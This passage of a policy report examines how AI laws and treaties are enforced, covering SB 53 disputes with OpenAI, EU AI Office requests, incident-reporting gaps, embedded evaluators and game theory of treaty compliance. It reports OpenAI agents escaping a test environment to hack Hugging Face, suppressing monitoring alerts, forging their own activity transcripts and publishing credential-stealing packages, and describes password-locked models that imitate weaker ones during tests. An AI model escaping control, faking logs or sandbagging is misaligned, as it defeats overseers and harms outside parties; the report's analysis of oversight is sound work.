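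The agency had also reviewed 32 companies that had posted audits and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential violations, including some over the independence of the companies' auditors and the quality of the data. These companies had made a visible effort to comply, and the review did not cover the much larger number that had posted nothing.

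The 17 cases remain unproven. The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but refused to commit to investigating all 17. It also declined to study why it receives so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violators itself. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This defence is weak because the agency mostly waits for complaints, and the hotline sends most of them elsewhere.

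*Null Compliance* says the law gives the agency no proactive powers of investigation, but the state's auditors found that the law allows proactive enforcement and the agency rarely uses it. The auditors are probably right, since the agency defended its approach by citing a shortage of resources.

### OpenAI and California's SB 53

SB 53 avoids part of the problem seen in New York City, because OpenAI is clearly a large frontier developer. But it's still hard to tell whether OpenAI has complied. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, made two sets of allegations against the company in 2026.

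The earlier dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own safety framework required extra safeguards because of the model's hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to operate independently over long periods, and it believed this model lacked that ability. Fortune (2026) reported that the company admitted the wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode had read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked such independence, since an older and weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work.

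The September allegation is simpler. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May to satisfy the law, sets three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI systems. The company said it would assess every new model and assign it a tier for each danger, with different precautions for each tier. Forlini reports that the system cards (the safety documents that accompany a release) for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra include no tiers. The Midas Project alleges at least three violations, which at the maximum penalty would cost OpenAI $3 million.

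OpenAI denies breaking the law. It says its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its safety work, and that the newer framework explains how that work fits particular legal requirements. OpenAI described the newer framework in similar terms when it was published. The company did assess GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older framework, and gave Astra the highest rating for cyber risk.

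This answers the complaint better for hacking than for loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of loss of control, so there may be no substitute for the missing tier. OpenAI may still have assigned tiers internally without publishing them. In that case, the dispute would depend on what the law and the framework require it to disclose. Forlini could check the system cards but would need access to the company's records to determine whether OpenAI did the assessments.

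California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has such access, at least in principle. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. His office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. He sued the company on November 16, but mainly over a different matter, the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

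IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, one for public nuisance and one under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither is a direct claim for penalties under SB 53, and nothing in the article concerns the missing tiers. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and ran dangerous tests without adequate safeguards. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman said that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. No court has ruled on the allegations.

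The older laws may give the state more leverage than SB 53 does. The civil penalty is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but California also wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. Counting only enforcement under AI laws would therefore understate the legal risk these companies face.

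The parties also disagree about how far OpenAI has cooperated. Bonta's office says the full extent of the problem is unknown because the company has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. By the state's own account, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and Bonta cited the figure publicly when he sued.

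### Europe's first requests for information

The European Commission first used its new powers over general-purpose models on August 29, 2026. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, its AI Office sent two groups of formal requests for information. One group concerned safety and security, including how companies protect their models, use independent evaluators and monitor the models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

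The second group went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of the material they used to train their models and had taken no part in the AI Office's informal talks on compliance. The Commission had therefore tried persuasion before turning to legally binding questions, much as Ayres and Braithwaite recommended.

A company that receives a request for information has been asked to explain what it has done, but has not been found in breach. Some recipients may have a good answer. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, models on the market before August 2025 had until August 2027 to comply, so an older model without a summary could still be within the law. A company may also dispute that its product is a general-purpose model, or that it offers the product in Europe.

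A compliance rate cannot be calculated from the 30 companies either, because it is unclear how many providers owe a summary, and some without one may have avoided a request by joining the informal talks. The briefing records no fine or finding of breach from either group of requests. Still, the duty to publish a summary of training data is among the Act's easier ones to check, since anyone can look for the summary on a company's website. More than 30 companies had neither published one nor joined the talks.

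### Staying outside a rule lawfully

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The voluntary code details how a company can meet its duties under the AI Act. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond what the Act requires. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

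Meta's refusal to sign the code does not show that it intends to resist the Act, though critics of regulation could easily read it that way. A company that intended to obey the Act but disliked the code's extra commitments would also have refused. The Act still applies to Meta. By not signing, the company avoided any demands in the code that exceed the Act, but it gave up a recognised way of showing compliance, so it must find another and can expect more questions from the Commission.

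Anthropic's revision of its policy is a more serious problem for anyone who relies on voluntary commitments. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to pause developing more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready for them. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

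Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also pointed to a political climate that had turned against safety regulation. The first reason is James Miller's argument about nations in an AGI race applied to companies, and it may well be correct. But competitors are often close behind in this industry, and a company is most tempted to skip precautions when they are. The new policy exempts that situation, even though it is where the old promise would have mattered most.

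In Anthropic's favour, it made the change openly and explained it. The new policy also commits the company to publishing safety roadmaps and risk reports. Anthropic had separately signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the company's thresholds. Whether the revised policy is consistent with that promise depends on where Anthropic sets its thresholds.

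Part of Calvin's complaint in the Codex dispute was that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before releasing the model. Rewriting the disputed passage first would have given OpenAI a much better legal defence without changing the model's safeguards.

### Which duties companies keep

The individual indicators in Wang and colleagues' study give the best clue to which promises companies keep, because the same 16 companies made all of those promises.

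| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Say what the model should not be used for | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company reported its model's capabilities, which also advertises the model. Warnings about improper use are easy to give and help to shift blame to the customer. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Effort and self-interest can't explain every score, however. Helping citizens understand AI is easy and good publicity, and the zero score for this is probably due more to a vague promise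 and strict scoring than to reluctance.

The method also favours some duties over others. Researchers who look only at published documents will find that companies do best at publishing documents.

Companies seem least willing to publish information that an opponent could use against them. New York employers withheld audits that might have supported discrimination claims, and OpenAI's count of its lost agents appeared in a lawsuit. Lawmakers could reduce this reluctance by protecting companies from liability for what they disclose under a safety rule, but this would weaken the older laws that give states the most leverage.

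Large companies with a reputation to protect did better than the rest in the White House study. The second group of European requests went to companies that had ignored an invitation to talk. Both findings fit the worry that the least careful developers are also the least likely to comply, but this is only a suspicion because none of the studies measured how dangerous each company's work was.

Better drafting would remove some of the uncertainty. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments name a specific goal, state what evidence would prove that a company had met it, and apply only to companies for which they make sense. The Seoul promise to publish a framework came close to this standard, which makes it easy to identify the eight companies that missed it. New York City could meet most of the standard by requiring every employer that uses hiring software to file a short public statement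 of whether the law covers it, and why. Failing to file would then be a violation, and investigators could check whether a filed statement was true.

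## What a regulator can find out

A company's statement that it complies is useful to a regulator only if the regulator can check it, and the company holds most of the evidence. A domestic regulator can get information in six main ways.

| Channel | Who controls the information | What it can reveal | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | The company | How the company judges its own risks | The company can look less hard, or miss the problem |
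| Document requests | The company, though the regulator picks the questions | Internal records | The regulator has to know what to ask for |
| Tests | Whoever runs them, on a model that the company supplies | How the model behaves | The model may behave differently in use |
| Audits | The auditor, within the access that the company grants | Whether the company follows its own procedures | The company often chooses and pays the auditor |
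| Incident reports | The company | What has already gone wrong | The legal definition may not cover the event |
| Whistleblowers | An employee | What the company is hiding | Employees may not know, or may fear for their jobs |

### What counts as an incident

OpenAI told the European Commission's AI Office about the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. EU law may not have required it to, for reasons set out in LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. Developers of the most capable models must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office. The AI Act counts an incident as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to

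- a death or serious harm to someone's health,
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

On a literal reading of the reporting rules, nobody has to tell the regulator about an attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which 700 AI agents broke into the company. Nobody died, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and nothing made public points to a serious enough breach of fundamental rights. The remaining ground for reporting is harm to property, but "property" here seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none.

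Lawmakers wrote this definition for AI systems that have a specific purpose. They added the rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but did not adapt the definition. Companies find the definition hard to apply even to the systems lawmakers had in mind, because the Act leaves many of its terms undefined or vague (DLA Piper, 2025).

The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that also count "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to a model. Its examples include cyberattacks and a model copying its own parameters out of a secure environment. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, has similar wording. LawAI thinks this reading fits the purpose of the law, but neither the guidelines nor the code binds the courts, so a company could still argue for the literal definition.

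OpenAI did not report an earlier incident to the AI Office. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of code for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The company has also not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The duty to report is so unclear that OpenAI may not have broken any rule by not reporting the RubyGems incident.

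California's SB 53 has four categories of reportable incident. Theft of a frontier model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The third category requires harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which the developer has to judge for itself. If a foreign government stole a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would often not have to report the theft.

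LawAI points out that even when SB 53 requires a developer to report an incident, the report only has to include when the incident happened, why it is reportable, whether the model was in internal use, and a "short and plain" description. The law gives the state's Office of Emergency Services no power to demand a follow-up report or a technical investigation.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that only China and the EU had adopted these reporting duties for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California may soon improve its version, because an executive order requires state officials to recommend a definition of an incident that covers events like the Hugging Face attack. LawAI suggests listing events that a developer can observe, such as a model bypassing its controls, and requiring a report whether or not harm follows. It also suggests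 requiring developers to maintain procedures for detecting incidents, because a company could otherwise avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

### Models used only inside the company

Customers, journalists and competitors can try a released model, and some will complain if it misbehaves. None of them can see a model in internal deployment, meaning one that its developer uses inside the company before or without releasing it publicly. The main model behind the Hugging Face attack was deployed internally, and OpenAI said it was "not intended for public release".

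Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a model's final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, adds that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. An evaluator who sees only the finished model can't tell whether the company monitors every internal use of it.

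The EU's AI Act applies to models that a company has placed on the EU market, and lawyers disagree about how far it covers unreleased ones. The Hugging Face attack was easier to bring under the Act because a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. OpenAI released Sol on July 9, when the incident was already under way. If only unreleased models had been involved, OpenAI would have had a better argument that it had no obligations to the AI Office.

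California asks developers directly about internal deployment, through quarterly summaries like those New York will collect from 2027. But the summaries cover only the risk assessments a developer chooses to carry out, so it can limit what the state learns by assessing its models less thoroughly.

An honest company can also fail to report something it doesn't know about. According to the Associated Press, California notes in its lawsuit that OpenAI had discovered internally deployed agents that could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack forged transcripts of their own activity. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that the agents had escaped. If OpenAI missed the signs, even a candid report written that week would have left out the escape.

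Document requests partly solve this, because the regulator chooses the questions. The European Commission can fine a company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer, and it can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient. Businesses that build products on a model can also file complaints with the AI Office. According to Mondaq's briefing, these complaints will probably become a more important source of leads. But those businesses see only the released model, and a regulator is unlikely to request the logs of an internal incident it has never heard of.

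### Passing the test and breaking the rule

Volkswagen is the standard example of a company that passed a test while breaking the rule. It fitted 11 million diesel vehicles with "defeat devices" that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University measured some of the cars on the road and found emissions far above the American limit. Volkswagen gave regulators false or incomplete explanations for the discrepancy. In August 2015, an employee defied supervisors' instructions and told the regulators about the devices, and the company admitted the truth shortly afterwards.

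To expose Volkswagen, regulators needed a measurement that the company did not control, and then somebody who knew the explanation. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have been enough.

*Certified Safe* (2024) retells the case as a warning for AI. It proposes that developers of the largest models should need a regulator's approval, as aircraft manufacturers do. A developer would need permission before a large training run. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of safety requirements and on experiments to show that the model met each one. The regulator would then specify how the developer could use the model, and any other use would be illegal. No frontier law in force is this strict.

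The proposal rates secret training as a minor obstacle, because few data centres can train a frontier model and American law then required owners to report the location and capacity of the largest computing clusters. That judgement now looks optimistic, because in January 2025 President Trump revoked the order that required this reporting.

It is uncertain whether a regulator could detect fraudulent test results. It could repeat a random or secret sample of the experiments, but Boeing misled the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the 737 MAX, and later paid over $2.5 billion in connection with the fraud. *Certified Safe* takes the FAA's process as its model.

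The most serious enforcement problem is deployment without approval. A developer could get one model approved and then give customers another. It could also copy a model after a supervised training run and let its engineers use the copy in secret. Researchers have shown that a developer can "password-lock" a model, so that it imitates a weaker one until somebody enters the password. This is close to a defeat device in a diesel car, but harder to expose, because anyone can buy a car and measure its exhaust, while outsiders can't test a model that a company runs secretly on its own servers.

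*Certified Safe* predicts that companies would cheat only in extraordinary circumstances, because models go out of date within a year or so and a developer caught cheating would risk slower and stricter reviews of its next model. This argument is good for ordinary years, but the paper also acknowledges that secret deployment would be most tempting when immensely valuable AI seemed close, which is also when approval would matter most.

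Volkswagen's engineers had to design their defeat device, but an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently without anyone at the company intending it. Evaluators call this ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness.

### When test results can enforce a rule

Even if nobody cheats on the tests, the regulator sees how a model behaves on only a limited number of examples, so a bad model may pass by chance and a good one may fail. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) examines when a regulator with such limited evidence can keep every non-compliant provider out of the market while letting every compliant one in.

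In this scheme, the regulator charges an entry fee and offers licences whose value depends on the test results. A provider knows how its own model behaves, so it can work out what each licence would earn on average. The scheme succeeds if every non-compliant provider expects to lose money and stays away, and every compliant provider expects at least one licence to earn more than the fee.

Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme exists if and only if the set of probability distributions of test results that break the rule is convex and closed. Convex means that any random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant, and closed means that the set includes its own boundary.

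Take a rule that a medical model must score above 75% on each of two tests, one about adults and one about children.

| Model | Adults | Children | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | Fails |
| B | 70% | 90% | Fails |
| A or B at random, half the time each | 80% | 80% | Passes |

A provider that owns models A and B can pass without improving either, by picking one at random for each question, with equal odds. Half the questions about children still go to the model that answers them badly.

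Changing the fee doesn't help, because any licence that deters both A and B also deters an honest provider whose test results match those of the mixture. Suppose entry costs $10 million, and under a particular licence A would earn $8 million on average and B $9 million. Neither would apply. The mixture would earn the average, $8.5 million, so its owner wouldn't apply either. An honest provider with a single model that scores 80% on both tests could produce exactly the same pattern of results as the mixture. It would then also expect $8.5 million and stay away, although it complies.

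Checklists often have this problem, because a provider breaks the rule by failing any one item. The regulator could treat the mixtures as non-compliant too, but would then lose some good providers. It could also set a single threshold for the average of the two scores. That rule meets the mathematical condition, but a threshold of 75% would admit both A and B.

Singh and colleagues simulated a regulator that banned three patterns of test results and a provider that mixed the three in equal parts. The regulator granted a licence when it compared the mixture with each banned pattern separately, but not when it had also banned mixtures of the patterns.

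The theorem covers only perfect screening, so a checklist that fails the condition may still keep out most bad providers. It also assumes that providers want to maximise their expected profit and that a model behaves the same in the test as in use. Volkswagen violated the second assumption by making cars that behaved differently in tests than on the road, and a carefully priced licence would not have kept it out.

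### The regulators' staff

A regulator needs people with technical skills to read documents and run tests, and AI companies want to hire them too. The EU's AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports a total of 71 staff in the two units that handle compliance and the risks of the most advanced models, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027.

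That may still be too few. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If the Commission fills all the new posts, the two units will have about 110 people, though this count may not cover exactly the same jobs as Pour Demain's. Funding the posts also does not guarantee that suitable people will take them. The office previously had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

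SB 53 doesn't let California's Office of Emergency Services order an investigation, however large the office is. The state's attorney general can investigate under general powers, as Bonta has done with OpenAI. Illinois also leaves enforcement to its attorney general, whose office has many other laws to enforce.

Regulators could save work by pooling what they learn. The AI Act allows European regulators to share information with American ones, so the AI Office could pass on a report that no American law required. California is allowed to share incident reports with the federal government, but its authority to share them with other states is less clear. The state can't warn other developers exposed to the same failure.

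### Employees and outside evaluators

*Certified Safe* recommends protecting and rewarding whistleblowers, because an employee may be the only person able to tell a regulator about a secret deployment. It cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which awarded whistleblowers more than $500 million in 2021. California's SB 53 already protects employees who report dangers, and the AI Office has a complaint and whistleblower tool, according to the news site Forkast.

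Formal protection may not be enough to make people talk. In the weeks after OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access, it fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them over how they communicated with such evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI disputes this account. Whoever is right, a law that protects reports to the government may not protect a conversation with a private evaluator.

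Independent audits don't depend on an employee being willing to speak up. Illinois will require one every year from 2028. In New York City, auditors of hiring software said that clients had paid for audits and then withheld the results, which suggests that it matters who decides what to publish.

AI companies are now arguing with evaluators over the same question. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two unnamed people who said that in early October both companies were seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions.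 It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it removes confidential information but does not seek approval over the full text, and that evaluators may disclose any major redactions.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025 and that Anthropic will fund the evaluation. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a company if they do other significant business with it. On October 15, Anthropic announced a more independent arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR,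 a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and METR will publish its risk assessments.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with four pilots, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and that Goodfire will analyse models during training. The nonprofit Transluce will spend six weeks on site checking whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six Apollo staff will investigate whether models try to subvert the company's controls, including during internal deployment. That is a large effort for one question at one company, given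 that the AI Office's safety unit has just over 40 people to cover the whole industry.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge because the evaluators do not get an employee's level of access. Apollo's own reference to "scoped rules of access" supports this. The pilots are also short and voluntary, and OpenAI could decline to renew them after an embarrassing report. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

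The evaluators work under agreements with the companies, so a regulator may learn only what the evaluators publish. But Apollo has secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If it reports that OpenAI withheld certain records, the European Commission will know which documents to request.

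## Why states break agreements or exempt themselves

A company that breaks an AI law may face a regulator and a court, but no comparable body has authority over governments. If a state breaks a treaty, the others can complain, impose sanctions or stop complying themselves. A treaty limiting AI development would therefore last only as long as each government expected to do better by keeping it than by cheating.

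### A two-state game

Suppose governments A and B agree not to train AI models above a certain size, and each then secretly decides whether to keep the agreement or break it. The payoffs in the table are invented.

| | B keeps the agreement | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the agreement** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If cheating always stays secret, A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whatever B does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if B is honest, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would each get if both were honest.

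Detection can change the result. Let *d* be the chance that the other side discovers the cheating in time, after which both race. Cheating on an honest partner then pays, on average,

4(1 − *d*) + 1*d* = 4 − 3*d*

Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so it is the better choice when *d* is above one third. If a secret lead is worth 10, perhaps because the leader could dominate its rival militarily, cheating has an expected value of 10 − 9*d*, and keeping the agreement is better only when *d* exceeds 7/9, or about 78%.

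These thresholds assume that the other government is honest. If a lead is again worth 4, *d* is one half, and A thinks there is a probability *q* that B is cheating, then honesty is worth 3 − 2.5*q* to A on average and cheating is worth 2.5 − 1.5*q*. A should therefore keep the agreement only if *q* is below one half. If *d* is 90%, A should keep it as long as *q* is below about 94%. James Miller claims that most nations would break an AGI treaty because secret programmes are so easy to run, which amounts to assuming that *d* is low. Good monitoring, if anyone can build it, would reassure honest governments as well as deter dishonest ones.

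The game is played only once, which often makes cheating look better than it is. According to the political scientist Dai, work on international institutions since the mid-1980s has relied largely on a repeated version, in which reciprocity and reputation can deter cheating. Suppose cheating is always discovered one round later, and both sides then race in every round that follows. Restraint holds if each government values the next round at more than a third of the present one, or more than 7/9 if the lead is worth 10. Repetition doesn't deter cheating if a lead is so decisive that the loser has no next round in which to retaliate.

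The model also leaves out false alarms. If an honest government has a 20% chance of facing a mistaken accusation that ends the agreement, the payoff from restraint is only 2.6, and *d* has to exceed 47%. But the payoff of 1 for racing may be much too high. A government that expected a race to end in catastrophe would set it far lower, and might also value its own secret project at less than 4. A real treaty would have more than two parties, and they would disagree about every number in the table.

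### What a lead is worth

The physicist Koonin (2026) argues in *Regulating AI Development* that the gain from cheating is large and will grow. AI helps a country's intelligence, cyber operations and logistics as well as its economy, so a government that accepted limits while a rival ignored them would lose both power and money. He summarizes the history of arms control as "nations comply when compliance is cheap and defect when it is not". He expects democracies to comply openly and authoritarian states to treat compliance as optional, so he thinks a treaty would restrain only the countries that worry him least.

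Koonin's main analogy is climate policy, where results have fallen far short of the ambitions of the Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris agreements. But most of that shortfall broke no legal obligation. The Copenhagen Accord was not legally binding, and under the Paris Agreement each country sets its own target and has no legal duty to meet it. Kyoto's targets were binding, but the United States never ratified the protocol and Canada withdrew. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) found that all 36 countries that took full part in the first round complied. Some found it easy because the collapse of Eastern European industry after 1990 had already cut their emissions. This fits Koonin's view that states comply when it is cheap, but it suggests that a state facing an expensive target is more likely to leave, or never join, than to cheat.

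Koonin also argues that domestic politics makes restraint on AI "probably unsustainable", even if governments sign a treaty. A country that gives up nuclear weapons loses only weapons, whereas one that limits AI development may also lose better cancer diagnosis, faster drug discovery and higher crop yields. He expects doctors, farmers and software developers to press governments to lift the limits. He notes that American opposition to AI is mostly about how people use it and how much energy it consumes, and much less about whether the country should stay at the frontier.

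The argument is weaker against a narrow limit than a broad one. A ban on training models larger than today's largest would leave hospitals free to use and improve the models they have. They would lose whatever larger models could have added, but nobody can measure that in advance, and voters seldom campaign for benefits they have never had. Countries sometimes give up useful technology for a long time. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, though this did not give a rival a military advantage.

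Koonin accepts much of this for specific applications. He would support agreements on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, AI-assisted design of biological or chemical weapons, and AI attacks on nuclear command systems. Countries would lose few benefits by giving these up, so governments would have less to gain by cheating.

A different reply is that a lead in AI is worth less than governments suppose. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, attacks what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the policy of giving up safety rules to beat a rival. He argues that it makes sense only if

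- a burst of speed produces a lasting lead,
- safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and
- the lead adds more to national security than careless development takes away.

Abiri's best evidence is about whether a country can keep a lasting lead in AI. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though American companies attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China. Methods spread through published research, openly released models and researchers who change jobs.

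Newer figures suggest that the two countries are less evenly matched. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its index, which combines several benchmarks. SiliconANGLE reported that month that Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its latest model, ahead of the other leading open-weight models. The two measures aren't comparable, and neither shows how many months separate the countries, but Abiri's figures are no longer enough to show a tie. His claim that rules cost developers little has even weaker support, since much of the research behind it concerns environmental regulation.

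If Abiri is right, the secret lead in the game is worth much less than 10, and possibly less than 3, because the rival soon catches up and the rushed model endangers its owner. Restraint would then be the better choice even without inspections, provided each government expected it from the other. But a lead of a few months may be enough to do serious damage. Anthropic said in April 2026 that an unreleased model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, and a government that had such a model first could exploit them before anyone fixed them. Abiri accepts that the value of a short lead depends on what a country can do with it. Governments will also act on what they believe a lead is worth, even if they are wrong.

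### Whether China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that China strongly favors arms control on AI, partly because "Beijing intends to cheat". Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They expect that American law would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They also think that China is behind in building models and chips, and would gain if everybody else slowed down.

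They cite no document or official for the claim about China's intentions. Their support for it is indirect:

- They say that China has long taken the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations, and give one article about the decline of the American telecoms company Lucent as an example.
- They compare China with Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and with the Soviet Union during the Cold War.
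- They describe smuggling and other ways round American export controls. Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review of tender documents found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services.

The evidence on chips shows that Chinese buyers will evade American rules, which matters for designing limits on computing power. But China never agreed to those rules, so we can infer little from the evasion about whether it would keep a treaty it had signed. Versailles is also a limited comparison, because the victors imposed it on a defeated country. The trade record is more relevant, though one company's history is weak evidence of how a government approaches treaties in general. The Soviet comparison is the best, because at least one Soviet violation was enormous.

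China's stated positions also fit badly with the idea that it wants a strict treaty in order to break it. In July 2025 it published an action plan for global AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg see this as an attempt to write the rules and speed the spread of technology to China. But at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, China's representative, Wu Zhaohui, insisted that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. The same year, China's UN ambassador accused "a certain developed country", plainly the United States, of seeking technological hegemony and obstructing others' progress. Abiri reads China's 2023 governance initiative as a warning against any framework that would contain its progress, and therefore as a rejection of enforceable limits. If he is right, China is offering to cooperate without accepting the kind of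 limit that Dodge and Hochberg fear it would violate.

Public statements are poor evidence of intentions, since a government planning to cheat is unlikely to announce it. One can suspect China of cheating without assuming anything particular about its government, because in the game any government cheats when the gain is large and detection is unlikely.

The United States has also given rivals reason to doubt its compliance with arms agreements, although Dodge and Hochberg say that American institutions ruled out cheating on them during the Cold War. The 1972 SALT I agreement barred each side from deliberately hiding its missiles from the other's satellites, but after signing it the United States put opaque shelters over missile silos during construction work. Fifty years earlier, the Washington Naval Treaty had limited converted aircraft carriers to 33,000 tons, and two American ones came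 closer to 36,000. These were minor next to Japan's violations of the naval treaty, but a suspicious rival would remember them.

### The dispute over why states break treaties

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that governments seldom break treaties deliberately. States spend years negotiating a treaty, so its terms usually suit them. Once it is in force, officials follow it by default because reconsidering every obligation would take too much time. Most officials also feel bound by law.

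The two American lawyers admitted that nobody could prove this assumption with statistics. They asked how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They thought it was equally impossible to test the opposite view, that states keep treaties only when it suits them. Koonin's summary has the same problem, since he can say that any obligation a state keeps imposes little burden on it.

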